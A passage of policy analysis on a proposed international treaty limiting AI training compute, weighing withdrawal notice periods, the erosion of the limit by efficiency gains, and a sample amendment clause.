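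Finke would still let a party withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre in that time, and the parties should be able to stay ahead of it. If no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice. A party that disliked the limit could leave long before an ordinary amendment took effect, so the review procedure would have to finish before a withdrawal could take effect.

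Five years is also a long time to leave the limit unchanged, because AI would keep improving under it, as Finke acknowledges. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the limit after five years would match one about 240 times as large at the start. The limit might therefore need to fall several times before anyone knew when raising it would be safe.

A review body could find out how quickly this was happening by testing models trained within the limit, as Scher and colleagues propose. If models of the same size became much more capable from one year to the next, the limit would have to fall to have the same effect. For example, a clause might read: "The Director-General may lower the limit for 30 days. The Conference may extend that change by a simple majority, and may raise the limit by a majority of three quarters." This makes the limit easier to lower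 than to raise, which suits anyone who fears irreversible harm. A government that expects large benefits from AI would want the opposite, or at least a floor below which the limit could not fall without its consent.
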